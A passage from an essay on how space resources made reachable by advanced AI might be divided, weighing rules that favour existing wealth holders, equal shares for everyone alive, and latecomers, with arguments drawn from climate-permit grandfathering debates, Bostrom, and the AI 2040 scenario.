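# Newly accessible resources after the AI transition: should existing holders or latecomers be favoured?

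## What is being allocated, and who counts as a latecomer

Dividing up a newly accessible resource is an old problem in law and economics. Governments have had to decide who may farm a frontier, fish a stretch of sea or land aircraft at a crowded airport. Each time, they could favour the people already there or reserve some of the resource for people who arrived later. Advanced AI may pose the same problem on a much larger scale by making the energy and matter of space, which nobody now uses, practical to reach.

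Suppose people have asked an AI system to divide up the reachable galaxies. There are billions of these, but most of the galaxies that telescopes can see are out of reach, because the universe is expanding and they are receding too fast for any ship to catch. The AI can administer whatever rule it is given, but someone has to choose one. The rule could give people galaxies in proportion to what they own at the time of the division, give every living person an equal share, or hold most of the galaxies back for minds that do not exist yet.

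The reason for giving the job to an AI is distance. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, gives the example of an aggressor who conquers an occupied galaxy. Neighbouring galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years, so a central government could hardly punish violations afterwards. The alternative in the essay's title is an AI enforcer that travels with each probe. But the rule would then leave with the probe too, and people on Earth may have no way to revise it. That would be lock-in, a state in which nobody can any longer change an early decision, and it was never a risk with airport slots.

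### How AI could open up space

Here, the transition means the period in which AI comes to do most economic and scientific work and makes new resources reachable. The Forethought researchers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that it could be short. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while they estimate that AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. This difference barely affects the total while AI does little of the work, but once AI labour rivals human labour, the total grows much faster. They conclude that a century of technological progress could arrive in under ten years, and they expect a burst of industrial growth to follow.

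Industrial growth links the AI transition to space because factories that robots build and run could multiply until they ran short of energy or materials, and Earth has a limited amount of both. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), Will MacAskill estimates that the solar system could provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. This is roughly consistent with the Sun's output of about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is a little over two billion times the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts that Earth intercepts. A firm that captured one millionth of the Sun's output would have about two thousand times as much power as all the sunlight falling on Earth.

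MacAskill worries that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could take enough of the solar system's resources to outgrow everyone else permanently, without using force. He also worries about resources outside the solar system. These are almost all the resources that anyone will ever use, so their allocation could shape the future for a very long time.

The timetable is conjecture, and MacAskill concedes that people who work on space governance don't plan for it, presumably because they think very rapid expansion is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years. If they are wrong, ordinary diplomacy will have very little time to work. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare human institutions in a tenfold speed-up to people living through the last century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

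It is also somewhat unclear what a "share" of space would be. *Resources Outside of the State*, a philosophical paper on the oceans and other areas beyond national borders, distinguishes property rights over a resource from rights of jurisdiction, which are roughly rights to make the rules about it. On Earth, a landowner usually has property rights and a state has jurisdiction. The owner of a distant galaxy might in practice have both, which would make the division of space matter more than a comparison with land or company shares suggests.

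### Three ways of being present at the start

Arguments about favouring "those present at the start" often conflate three meanings of the phrase: owning wealth, being alive, and being first to seize the resource.

On the wealth reading, the people who count are incumbents, those who hold wealth, power or a resource when the allocation rule takes effect. Someone with a thousandth of the world's wealth would get a thousandth of the galaxies. *On owning galaxies* disputes that anything like this would happen by default. It argues that an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed at the time. This seems a good reply to anyone who assumes that owning stock in an AI company will lead to owning star systems. It has less force against owners who can get their claims written into the rule beforehand.

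Being alive is a much wider qualification, covering more than eight billion people, most of them with little wealth. It requires a cut-off date by which a person must exist to receive a share. The list of claimants can then be a closed roll, fixed on that date, or an open roll, which later arrivals can join.

Under first possession, the rule that whoever first takes an unowned resource owns it, launch capacity is what matters. The race for space resources may start soon. Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, reports that NASA has promised roughly $20 billion over seven years for a base at the lunar south pole, and that SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing describes factories on the Moon that would build satellites from lunar material. *The Moon*, a post from the lunar policy group Open Lunar Foundation, adds that whoever arrives first could set the rules for everyone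 else, which is a larger prize than the ice or metal.

The three meanings apply to very different people. A schoolchild in Malawi gets a full share under a head count, next to nothing under a wealth rule, and nothing under first possession. A launch company founded a year after the cut-off date gets nothing under a head count of living humans, but gets whatever it can reach under first possession.

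Over time, a division by head count may also come to resemble a division by wealth. If holders may sell their shares, rich people can buy out poor ones. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint and points out that tradability is a design choice. Rich people can also buy the rockets needed to reach resources in space. A rule's effects therefore depend on both the initial shares and what holders may do with them afterwards.

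### Three kinds of latecomer

A latecomer is anyone who arrives after the rule takes effect. The word covers claimants who have little in common.

Later-born people cannot bargain over the rule, since none of them exists when others make it. Their numbers grow at a fairly predictable pace, though, and they can still inherit under a closed roll. What they receive depends on what their ancestors decided to keep and pass on, so some will inherit a galaxy and others will inherit nothing because an ancestor sold the claim on bad terms.

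Digital minds created later are a stranger case. A digital mind here means one that runs on computers, has interests that count morally, and can be copied. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill predicts that almost all future beings will be digital, because they can reproduce much faster than humans, run on less energy, survive in far more environments and travel more easily between stars. If he is right, an allocation rule that leaves out digital minds would exclude almost everyone. But giving each one an equal share on arrival would hand most of space to whoever runs the most copies.

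Later-arriving countries and firms are latecomers only because they lack the capability to use the resources sooner. Many already exist, with ambassadors and lawyers to speak for them, and diplomats have taken them the most seriously of all latecomers. The July 2025 *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, by Freeland and Ahmed, the chair and vice-chair of a United Nations working group, includes a duty to give due regard to states that cannot yet take part in using space resources but may wish to later. The draft mentions future generations mainly as a reason to look after the environment of space, and it does not mention digital minds.

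### The open questions and the default

MacAskill lists the questions an allocation would have to settle and says he has no good answers to them. Should all people get equal shares, and if so, do future generations, past generations and digital people get them too? What about people who place no value on owning a distant star system? May owners do as they like with what they own, including creating beings that suffer terribly? How much should be left untouched as nature reserves? He also asks what should belong to individuals and what to a collective, how the collective would make decisions, and what rules would govern contact with aliens.

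Without a deliberate choice, he expects "seizers keepers", in which whichever country or company grabs the resources first keeps them indefinitely. He calls this "reasonably likely", thinks it very unlikely to be the best arrangement, and warns that it could squander almost all the potential value of the future. He also thinks there will be little warning, perhaps a few years between people realising that widespread settlement is coming and the settlement itself.

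The last part of that forecast is the least certain, but the prediction about the default looks sound, because first possession needs no institution to bring it about. Every other candidate rule requires people to agree on it first and then enforce it. Present law probably can't secure either the agreement or the enforcement.

### The law in December 2026

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the basic text. Its Article II, as Salter quotes it, makes the Moon and other celestial bodies "not subject to national appropriation", whether by a claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. Article VI requires states to authorise and supervise what their private companies do in space. Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) notes that the treaty set up no court or police force to enforce these rules.

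In 2015 the US Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which lets American citizens and companies own, use and sell the resources they extract in space. The act disclaims any American sovereignty over the celestial bodies those resources come from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have similar laws.

Lawyers disagree about whether such laws fit the treaty's ban on appropriation. According to Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights*, some read the treaty as forbidding the appropriation of anything at all, while others think it covers only empty space and celestial bodies, so a company could own what it digs up. Salter goes further, arguing that a purely private settlement would escape the ban because a privately owned community does not extend any state's sovereignty. That position looks hard to defend if it means owning the ground,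 because Reason reports almost universal agreement that the ban on nations implies a ban on individuals.

The distinction between owning a celestial body and owning what is extracted from it may be adequate for a few tonnes of lunar ice, but it is much less useful at the scale of the transition. A company that may not own an asteroid, but may own every tonne it removes, can end up with the whole asteroid. The 2025 United Nations draft contained a possible clause against exhausting a site or destroying a celestial body, and another stating that extraction does not inherently amount to appropriation. Freeland and Ahmed placed both among the provisions on which the group had no common understanding. Some of the draft's wording, bracketed to mark it as unsettled, would exclude solar energy from the definition of a space resource, which would leave MacAskill's billionfold increase outside the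 principles.

The events of 2026 have not changed the binding rules. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) describes the working group's consolidated draft, published in September, as non-binding and still open to negotiation before the responsible subcommittee meets in April 2027. The Artemis Accords, an American-led set of practical expectations for lunar missions, had 70 signatories by August but are also non-binding. President Trump's proclamation of 3 November, *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (White House, 2026), declared the solar system and everything beyond it open to use and permanent settlement by American citizens, consistent with the country's international obligations. *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"* (Smith, 2026) points out that the proclamation provides neither direction nor funding. Later that month,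 *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn* (Pultarova, 2026) reported on researchers who want a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon.

### Permits, grandfathering and auctioning

No one has yet allocated anything as large as a galaxy, so the evidence has to come from smaller cases, and much of it comes from tradable pollution permits. A tradable permit is a right to do a limited amount of something, which its holder may use or sell. A government that wants to limit carbon emissions sets a total, issues permits that add up to it, and requires each firm to hand in one permit for every tonne it emits. The right to emit, which firms used to have for free, becomes a scarce asset with a market price, and the government has to decide who gets it.

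Grandfathering gives people or firms free rights in proportion to what they already hold or have used. Auctioning sells the rights to the highest bidders. An invented example shows the difference. Two power stations emit 80 and 40 tonnes, and the government sets a combined limit of 90. The larger station can cut 30 tonnes for €10 a tonne, while any other cut at either station costs €40 a tonne. Permits will trade between those two prices, say at €25. The larger station makes the cheap cuts and emits 50 tonnes, and the smaller one still emits 40.

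The two stations end up with 50 and 40 permits under both rules. With grandfathering, they receive 60 and 30, and the smaller buys ten from the larger. With an auction, they buy 50 and 40 and pay the treasury €2,250. As long as trading is cheap and no firm dominates the market, the choice of rule determines who gets the €2,250 but hardly affects how much each station emits. A third station that opens the following year must buy its permits under either rule, but under grandfathering its rivals received their initial permits for free.

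An important limit of the comparison with space is that grandfathering usually goes by past use, and nobody has used a galaxy. A grandfathered division of space would have to follow something else that incumbents hold, presumably wealth or power, and could not be justified by the argument that long use creates an entitlement. Governments can also correct a bad allocation of emission permits in a later round, which a one-time division of the galaxies would not allow.

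Proposals for dividing space fall into four broad positions. Defenders of existing holdings would divide it according to the wealth and power people have at the transition, either because they think holders have a right to it or because they think no agreement will last without the holders' consent. Others would give an equal share to everyone alive on a cut-off date, which is similar to the proposal that accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends. Advocates of latecomers would leave a large part of space unassigned so that people and minds who arrive after the transition can still claim some of it. Advocates of auctions would sell or lease the rights to space and share out the proceeds.

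## The case for honouring existing holdings

A rule that honours existing holdings could let people keep their houses, pensions and company shares through the transition. It could also use those holdings to decide how to divide things that nobody owns yet, such as galaxies. Philosophers and economists have mostly argued for something closer to the first, and it is doubtful whether their arguments also support the second.

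### Settled expectations

The most familiar argument is that people planned their lives around known rules. Suppose a nurse has paid into a pension fund for thirty years, going without holidays and a larger flat because she expected the law to protect her savings. If a government cancelled the fund's shares just as AI made them valuable, she would lose what she had made those sacrifices for, and other people who saw this would have less reason to save or invest. This would be wrong even if she hadn't deserved a high return, because she acted in good faith on rules she didn't write.

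A similar argument appears in the debate over who should cut greenhouse gas emissions. Knight's *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (2013) discusses a version from Wesley and Peterson, who noted that people in industrialised countries had built their lives around activities such as driving. Severe limits on emissions would defeat their expectation of continuing these activities and might greatly reduce their welfare. Knight agrees with Wesley and Peterson that the argument fails on the facts, because rich countries would mostly lose luxuries while poor countries would lose necessities. A more urgent claim can therefore outweigh people's expectations, even when those expectations are sincere.

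People have much weaker expectations about owning resources in space than about receiving their pensions. Hardly anyone has made plans that depend on owning such resources, and the Outer Space Treaty gives them little reason to. American law gives investors in space mining a better case, but only for the ore they extract. Expectations could grow stronger as the transition approaches. Someone who pays more for AI shares because he expects them to carry a claim on other star systems could complain that an equal division had ruined an investment he made in good faith, but he would have been betting on a rule that nobody had adopted.

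### Past use as a claim on the future

Few philosophers have liked grandfathering. Simon Caney, a political theorist who works on climate justice, wrote that it "seems perverse". He and several others object that it gives huge emission rights to rich polluters and very few to poor people who have polluted little. Caney also wrote that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended it, but at least one soon did.

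Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, starts from the theory of property that John Locke set out in the seventeenth century. In outline, the argument runs:

1. People may take part of an unused commons for themselves if they leave nobody worse off and take no more than they can put to good use.
2. For some time after industrialisation began, emitters used the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases within both limits.
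3. When a commons can't take any more use, people who used it within the limits keep a claim in proportion to their use.
4. The atmosphere does not differ from land in any way that would break the argument.
5. So past emissions give some claim to future emission rights.

The argument depends heavily on its second step. Bovens points out that the first steam engine in England did no harm to anyone in Tuvalu. He doesn't know when harmless use ended, but suggests that today's inequalities had roughly taken shape by then. He compares emitters who went over the limit for a long time without knowing it to fruit farmers who discover that their orchards draw on a water source that can't support them all. The farmers would have to cut back, but Bovens doubts that everyone in the area, including people who had never planted a tree, would then be due an equal share of the water.

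Bovens does not think the claim is absolute. If Americans once emitted a hundred times as much per head as Indians, he says, it would be close to moral madness to fix their rights at that ratio for ever. He borrows a case from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in which every well in a desert dries up except one. The owner may not charge whatever thirsty people will pay if his well survived by luck, but perhaps he may if it survived because he looked after it. Bovens concludes that ownership can lapse when it greatly burdens other people and the owner's advantage is not due to good stewardship.

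That is why he would accept grandfathering for boat licences on a crowded lake but would not accept strict grandfathering for emissions. A newcomer who can't get a boat licence can drive to another lake or take up another hobby, but a country without emission rights can't industrialise, so it can't earn the money to buy them. He therefore concedes much to Caney, but still holds that past use should count for something, alongside need and equality.

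Knight reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Locke. He argues that people who have built their lives around high emissions lose more welfare than others when they cut emissions to a given level, and that most leading theories of distributive justice give weight to such losses. Utilitarians care because the losses lower total welfare, and egalitarians because they leave some people worse off than others. He concludes that past emissions give a reason for larger future entitlements, though other reasons may outweigh it.

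In Knight's example, High and Low are equally rich, but High emits 10 tonnes and Low emits 5, and together they must come down to 10. Equal emission rights would make High cut 5 tonnes and Low cut nothing. Knight would instead give High about 6 tonnes and Low about 4, so that both make cuts but High still cuts more. He then adds a third party, Poor, who has a stronger claim than either. He suggests that she might get 6 tonnes if she shared 10 with High, and 7 if she shared 10 with Low.

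The claim therefore matters most between countries of similar wealth. In Knight's figures, Australia emitted about 18 tonnes per person and Germany about 9, so a common limit of 6 would require cuts of 67 and 33 per cent. Knight would let poor countries have whatever they need for development before rich countries divide the rest. This is a good defence against Caney's objection, but it makes grandfathering a small adjustment within a very large transfer away from the rich.

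Rudolf Schuessler's chapter *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* (2017), in a collection edited by Lukas Meyer and Pranay Sanklecha, rejects Bovens's Lockean justification and appeals to luck instead. Any argument of this kind has to show that people may keep what they gained through innocent good luck, as a lottery winner keeps the prize. It fits the atmosphere better than space, where nobody has gained anything by luck yet and the people who choose a rule for the galaxies would be deciding who benefits.

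### Do latecomers gain from early appropriation?

Another defence says that early owners benefit latecomers. In *The Institution of Property* (1994), the philosopher David Schmidtz disputes the assumption, common among writers on property, that whoever arrives first is luckier. He asks readers to compare themselves with the English colonists who founded Jamestown in 1607. The colonists had first pick of a great deal of land (or took it, since Powhatan people already lived there), but their lives were far worse than those of people who arrived centuries later, when all of it was taken.

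Schmidtz argues that appropriation leaves fewer things for people to appropriate, but not necessarily fewer things for them to own. Someone who owns a field has a reason to drain it, plant it and invent a better plough. Latecomers then get cheaper food, paid work and the plough. If the field stays open to everyone, each herder has a reason to graze it bare before the others do, and latecomers inherit barren land. On this view, concern for latecomers is a reason to let people appropriate things early.

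This seems largely right as an account of the last few centuries, at least for people whose land the settlers did not take. It holds because natural resources earn so little of the world's income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources at about 5 per cent. Almost all the rest pays for labour and for things people have made, so a person born without land can still do well by working.

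They expect the resource share to rise, presumably to 100 per cent, as civilisation approaches technological maturity and fills the available space with solar panels and robot factories. At that point Schmidtz's argument fails. No better technology is left to invent, so early owners have nothing new to pass on. Latecomers can't sell their labour, because machines do the work more cheaply. The stock of things that people can own has also stopped growing, because reachable matter and energy are limited. Latecomers would then have only what owners chose to give them or what a rule had reserved for them.

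The argument is stronger for the period before that. Whoever builds the first fuel depot on the Moon makes later missions cheaper, and leaving space alone wastes resources, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the energy and more galaxies move out of reach. These are reasons to start production, but production may no longer require owners. A farmer needed the promise of a harvest before he would drain a field. As Trammell and Patel say of the automated economy, a society that no longer depends on human effort doesn't have to encourage it by letting people keep a large share of what they earn. AI systems could build the depot, or collect the star's energy, on behalf of people who do not exist yet.

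### Continuity and the AI shareholder

Some defences of present holdings do not claim that the holders earned them. Without choosing between theories of justice, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* how the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, should change the weight that people of many political views already give to various goals. They think continuity is one goal that should gain weight.

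The paper warns that the AI transition could concentrate wealth and power, in the extreme case in a single owner. It could also cause what the paper calls permutation, in which a person's position before the transition does little to predict their position afterwards. Someone might dislike this on principle or because they expect to lose by it. A reasonably continuous path would keep order, let people trade and insure themselves before they know who will win, and keep both concentration and permutation from being larger than necessary.

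This goal only partly supports incumbents, because it counts against a further concentration of wealth as well as against a reshuffle. The paper adds two other goals. The first is universal benefit. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI still shares the risk that it will destroy humanity, so fairness requires that she also share in the gain. The second, which the paper calls epsilon-magnanimity, is that values and needs that could be met with a tiny fraction of a vastly richer world's resources should get that fraction. If the economy grew enough, 5 per cent of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year. Bostrom and his co-authors care less about whether an extremely rich state gives away 1 per cent or 10 per cent than about making sure it gives something.

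In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that people and governments all over the world be able to buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but, to protect owners, would promise not to nationalise them, single them out for punitive taxes or make foreign shareholders sell. In one version, founders and other key parties could hold shares that carry 1,000 votes each. He thinks established property law will hold up better under strain than a new scheme, partly because powerful shareholders would have a reason to defend it.

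Bostrom also argues that open investment would be less unequal than it sounds. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, 4.2 per cent of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be about 0.96. By this measure, open investment would be more equal than nationalisation by one country. An equal division among all living people would score 0, but Bostrom doubts that more inclusive schemes could win over the people who now hold power and money.

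Critics of the model complain that it would give extra ownership of the universe to founders and early investors who had made a catastrophe more likely. He replied that there should be a presumption against retroactively confiscating the gains of people who invested time or money under existing rules, and that blame could affect how much praise they get but not what they own. He added that governments could still tax them heavily, perhaps with an extra 10 per cent on incomes above a trillion dollars, so long as rates stayed well short of 100 per cent.

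The reply is reasonable for ordinary shareholders but less convincing for founders. In the climate debate, Axel Gosseries argued that people can't claim compensation for losing a privilege they should have recognised as illegitimate, any more than men can for losing the benefits of discrimination against women. Knight answered that an ordinary driver in a rich country never sees the harm directly and hears prominent people deny it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can't claim such ignorance, since all three signed a public statement in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction.

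### From things people own to things nobody owns

A simpler objection to the reply about confiscation is that nobody owns the galaxies yet, so a government can't confiscate them. If a rule gave every living person the same number of galaxies, the founder of an AI company would keep everything she already owns and receive some galaxies as well, though fewer than she hoped for. Treating such a rule as confiscation is the weakest step in the case for honouring existing holdings, and most of the arguments fail there.

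Bovens's argument depends on past use, which space lacks, and his two Lockean limits don't help much either. The first is that a claimant must leave enough for others. The first person to claim one galaxy among billions does so, but dividing all of them on a single day would leave nothing for latecomers. The second limit, against taking more than one can use, kept homesteads small because a family could plough only so much land. An owner whose robots build more robots could use a thousand galaxies, so the limit would hardly restrict anyone.

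Knight's argument doesn't justify favouring existing holders here either. He argues that people should be spared the pain of giving up something they have come to depend on, but a billionaire doesn't depend on a star system she has never visited. Under an equal division, she would lose only her rank. If anything, his reasoning favours people like Poor, who would gain more from each additional unit.

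Continuity comes closer to justifying a preference for existing holders, because sharing the resources of space equally would break sharply with the present order. Those resources are so much larger than present wealth that equal shares would swamp the differences between rich and poor. But people want continuity mainly to avoid chaos and to be able to plan, and equal shares announced well in advance would threaten neither.

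The best argument for giving existing holders a share of the new resources is probably that some of them helped make those resources accessible. Investors paid for the AI and the rockets that make space reachable, and it seems fair that they should get something for it. But this argument does not justify dividing the resources in proportion to wealth. Under that rule, someone with $50 million in Montana pasture would receive as many galaxies as someone with $50 million in an AI company, although the rancher contributed nothing to reaching them. The reward for contributing also does not have to be unlimited. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with any further profit going to a non-profit. OpenAI later announced plans to change that structure, but investors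 had put money in on those terms. Anything far beyond the return that persuaded them to invest would be a windfall that comes from the allocation rule and not from anything the holder did.

Property law sometimes gives new things to the owners of old ones, as when the owner of a cow also owns her calf. But existing assets don't produce galaxies the way a cow produces a calf, and a claim based on sending the probe that reaches a galaxy would rest on first possession, not wealth. Defenders of a wealth rule can still argue that rich and powerful people will block anything else, but that argument is about getting agreement and would apply equally if their wealth were stolen.

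### How unequal could it get?

Critics of this position fear an economy in which early owners end up with almost everything. Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without strong redistribution, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can use the extra tools, that correction stops, and the share of income going to owners of capital, historically between 20 and 40 per cent in developed countries, would rise towards 100 per cent.

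Income would then become at least as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient for American incomes before redistribution is 0.42, against 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell and Patel think that even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the coefficient for income could settle at, say, 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

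If the rich save more or earn higher returns, inequality keeps growing. If two fortunes start out equal and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 9, the larger will be about two and a half times the smaller after a century and more than 9,000 times the smaller after a thousand years. In a note sharing the essay, Patel predicted that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would control all the galaxies. Dividing space in proportion to wealth would bring about that kind of concentration much sooner.

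The forecast depends on many assumptions. It assumes that machines can replace human labour almost everywhere and that AI systems will keep respecting human property. It also assumes that wars, spendthrift heirs and large families will not break up the great fortunes, as they often have before. Finally, it assumes that the rich will not become unusually generous and that governments will not impose a steep global tax on capital. Trammell and Patel recommend such a tax, but they worry that investors would move their capital to any country that stayed out, or into space. The forecast follows if all these assumptions hold, but that is a lot to assume over centuries.

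Alexander doubts that the outcome would be so terrible. His January 2026 post, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, makes fun of well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear falling into a "permanent underclass". He thinks that a few oligarchs would own everything only in a narrow range of outcomes between human extinction and plenty for all. Even in that range, he says, the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of the galaxies belonging to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because Amodei has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth.

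Bostrom imagines a single owner of 1,000 galaxies who gives 0.1 per cent of them to the existing human population. That gift would be one galaxy of about 100 billion stars, or roughly twelve stars for each person alive, so nobody would be poor in any ordinary sense.

Such a gift is a weaker answer to people who worry about power, because the owner of a moon would have no say in how the donor ran the rest of the galaxy. It also depends on the donor's willingness to give, and Bostrom concedes that philanthropists might behave differently after such a profound change. The gift in the example also goes to people who are already alive. Alexander's earlier post imagines everyone receiving a basic income of $50,000 a year while investments grow a thousandfold annually. Anyone who saved half of it would have $25 million by the start of the second year. A thousand years later, the original eight billion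 people, including those who started poor, would be "as gods" to perhaps 92 billion born since.

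## The case for equal shares for everyone alive at the start

The eight billion people in Alexander's example would begin with very unequal savings. If space were divided by head count, everyone alive on the cut-off date would get the same claim to it, regardless of wealth or occupation.

Equal shares would be enormous. The reachable universe contains roughly 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way, or about 2.5 Milky Ways for each of eight billion people. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on how small a part of the cosmos humanity may end up with, estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are reachable, or half a galaxy each. These estimates vary with the assumed speed of the probes and with what counts as a galaxy, but half a galaxy the size of ours would still contain about 50 billion stars.

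### Reasons for counting heads

The most basic reason is that nobody made the galaxies, so nobody can claim one the way a builder can claim a house that wouldn't exist without her. Thomas Paine made this argument about land in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He thought that farmers owned the improvements they had made, but that the earth itself had been common property, so landowners owed everyone else a rent for it. He wanted to use this rent to pay each person £15 at age 21.

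If nobody made the galaxies, nobody has a special claim to them, but it doesn't follow that everybody has an equal claim. People could also leave them alone or manage them in common. The argument for equal shares must also assume that people will divide the galaxies and that none of them can give the others a good reason for getting more. Investors who paid for the probes do have such a reason, but everyone could share what remains after the investors receive a limited return.

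Equal shares are also easy to explain. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* wanted a rule that fits into a paragraph and that a fairly smart reader would recognise as reasonable. The commenter had no such paragraph for coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Simplicity matters because once anyone gets an exception to equal shares, everyone else can argue for their own. Some hard cases would remain, since a baby born a minute after the cut-off would get nothing and hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity.

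Equal shares may also win wide agreement, because everyone gets somewhere to live as they like without having to defeat anyone first. A defender of the rule in the same discussion compared it to religious toleration, which ended a long series of wars and has worked better than most other deals people have tried. Another commenter objected that many shares would go to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. A believer could tell an AI to keep her faithful forever, and others might copy her to prove their own devotion. The defender expected few people to do this and doubted that any dogma would stay the same for more than a couple of thousand years, which seems optimistic if an AI is enforcing it. A better reply is that withholding shares from fanatics requires somebody to decide who counts as one, and people would fight over that job.

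*On owning galaxies* doubts that present wealth will carry over into space, and it also rejects planning an equal distribution. But an AI that acted for humanity would need to weigh people's interests against each other, and giving each person equal weight is an obvious place to start.

### The version in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, contains the most detailed scheme of this kind. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips, hold AI at about the level of the best human experts for several years, and allow superintelligence only in 2040. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes a citizen's dividend that rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for rapidly falling prices. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance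 deal with the galaxies. Alexander says the team kept this material out of the main text because it feared policymakers in Washington would balk at reading what type of auction decides who gets how many galaxies.

Everyone receives a claim, which readers of the epilogue call a ticket. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement put its expected value at a ten-billionth of everything reachable, or two Milky Ways on the larger estimate. Holders may exchange tickets for assets on Earth. The LessWrong critic who called tradability a design choice says the epilogue concedes that this leaves the wealthy in control, and that it presents a permanent underclass as tolerable because its members would be rich by 2026 standards.

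The critic also reports two possible corrections. One is a waiting period before anyone may sell, which the team raises in the supplement, though it finds even that somewhat paternalistic. The supplement also raises the idea of releasing space in stages over many centuries. The other correction, mentioned in the epilogue, is a plan to give 10 per cent of the resources to people who behaved altruistically. This would reduce an ordinary share only slightly, from 2.5 Milky Ways to 2.25, but somebody would have to judge who had behaved altruistically. The critic thinks that people could easily game the test, and that anyone afraid of permanent poverty would ignore it and accumulate assets instead.

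The scenario forbids owners from practising slavery or torture, though the team admits that both are hard to define and that superintelligent AI may have to help. The team also suggests in passing that every probe carry an AI enforcer, an idea Forethought developed in its nightwatchman essay.

The epilogue details one possible answer, but the team doesn't treat it as final. One member told a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement that AI systems might by then be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all such problems, and that people should mostly leave the answers to them. Humans also might not be the only claimants. The team told another commenter that it would want to reward AI systems for cooperating, including the well-aligned ones, although the reward need not be a ticket.

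### What happens when people can sell

A simple model shows how far sales could undo the equal start. Count a person's total wealth as her assets on Earth plus the market value of her ticket, and suppose that everyone wants to hold the same fraction of that total, *s*, in space. All the tickets together must then be worth a fraction *s* of all wealth, so one ticket costs *s*/(1 − *s*) times the average person's assets on Earth. Each person spends a fraction *s* of her total wealth at that price. Someone whose assets on Earth are *k* times the average therefore ends up with this many tickets:

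*s* + (1 − *s*) × *k*

The result is a weighted average of equal shares, which would give everyone one ticket, and grandfathering by wealth, which would give each person *k* tickets. The more that people want to hold in space, the closer the result stays to equal shares.

| Fraction of wealth people want in space (*s*) | Price of a ticket, as a multiple of average Earth wealth | Final tickets, person with no Earth wealth | Final tickets, person with 1,000 times the average |
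|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 100.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 500.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 900.1 |

If most people care little about distant stars, trade moves the division nine tenths of the way back to grandfathering. That is also the case in which sellers get the least for their tickets, much as ordinary Russians got little for their privatisation vouchers after the Soviet collapse. Some sellers will also misjudge what their tickets are worth. The essay *Dos Capital* lists the conditions under which successful investors would end up owning galaxies, and one is that people can still make sensible investment decisions when they are intellectually outmatched. A goatherd negotiating with a fund that has a better AI adviser might not be able to. A waiting period would help her find out what a ticket is worth, but if she still wanted to sell afterwards, the same formula would apply.

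A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that sales would go this far, because there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. A shortage of money doesn't prevent sales by itself, since prices can fall. The world's assets total about $500 trillion today, or some $60,000 per ticket, and plenty of people would sell a galaxy they will never see for less. The doubt makes more sense as a prediction that people will refuse low offers, which in the model means *s* is close to 1.

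The scenario gives that prediction some support. In the AI Futures Project's economic model, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, and someone with a dividend of over a million dollars a year doesn't need to sell a galaxy to pay for an operation. Once people have all the houses and holidays they can use, space may be one of the few things they still want.

However, some people will want more space than others. If rich and poor people are equally likely to care about space, trade will mostly move galaxies to those who value them. But founders of rocket and AI companies probably care about space more than most people, and they have more money. If so, the drift towards grandfathering would be stronger than the table shows.

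### Lifespans and a ban on sales

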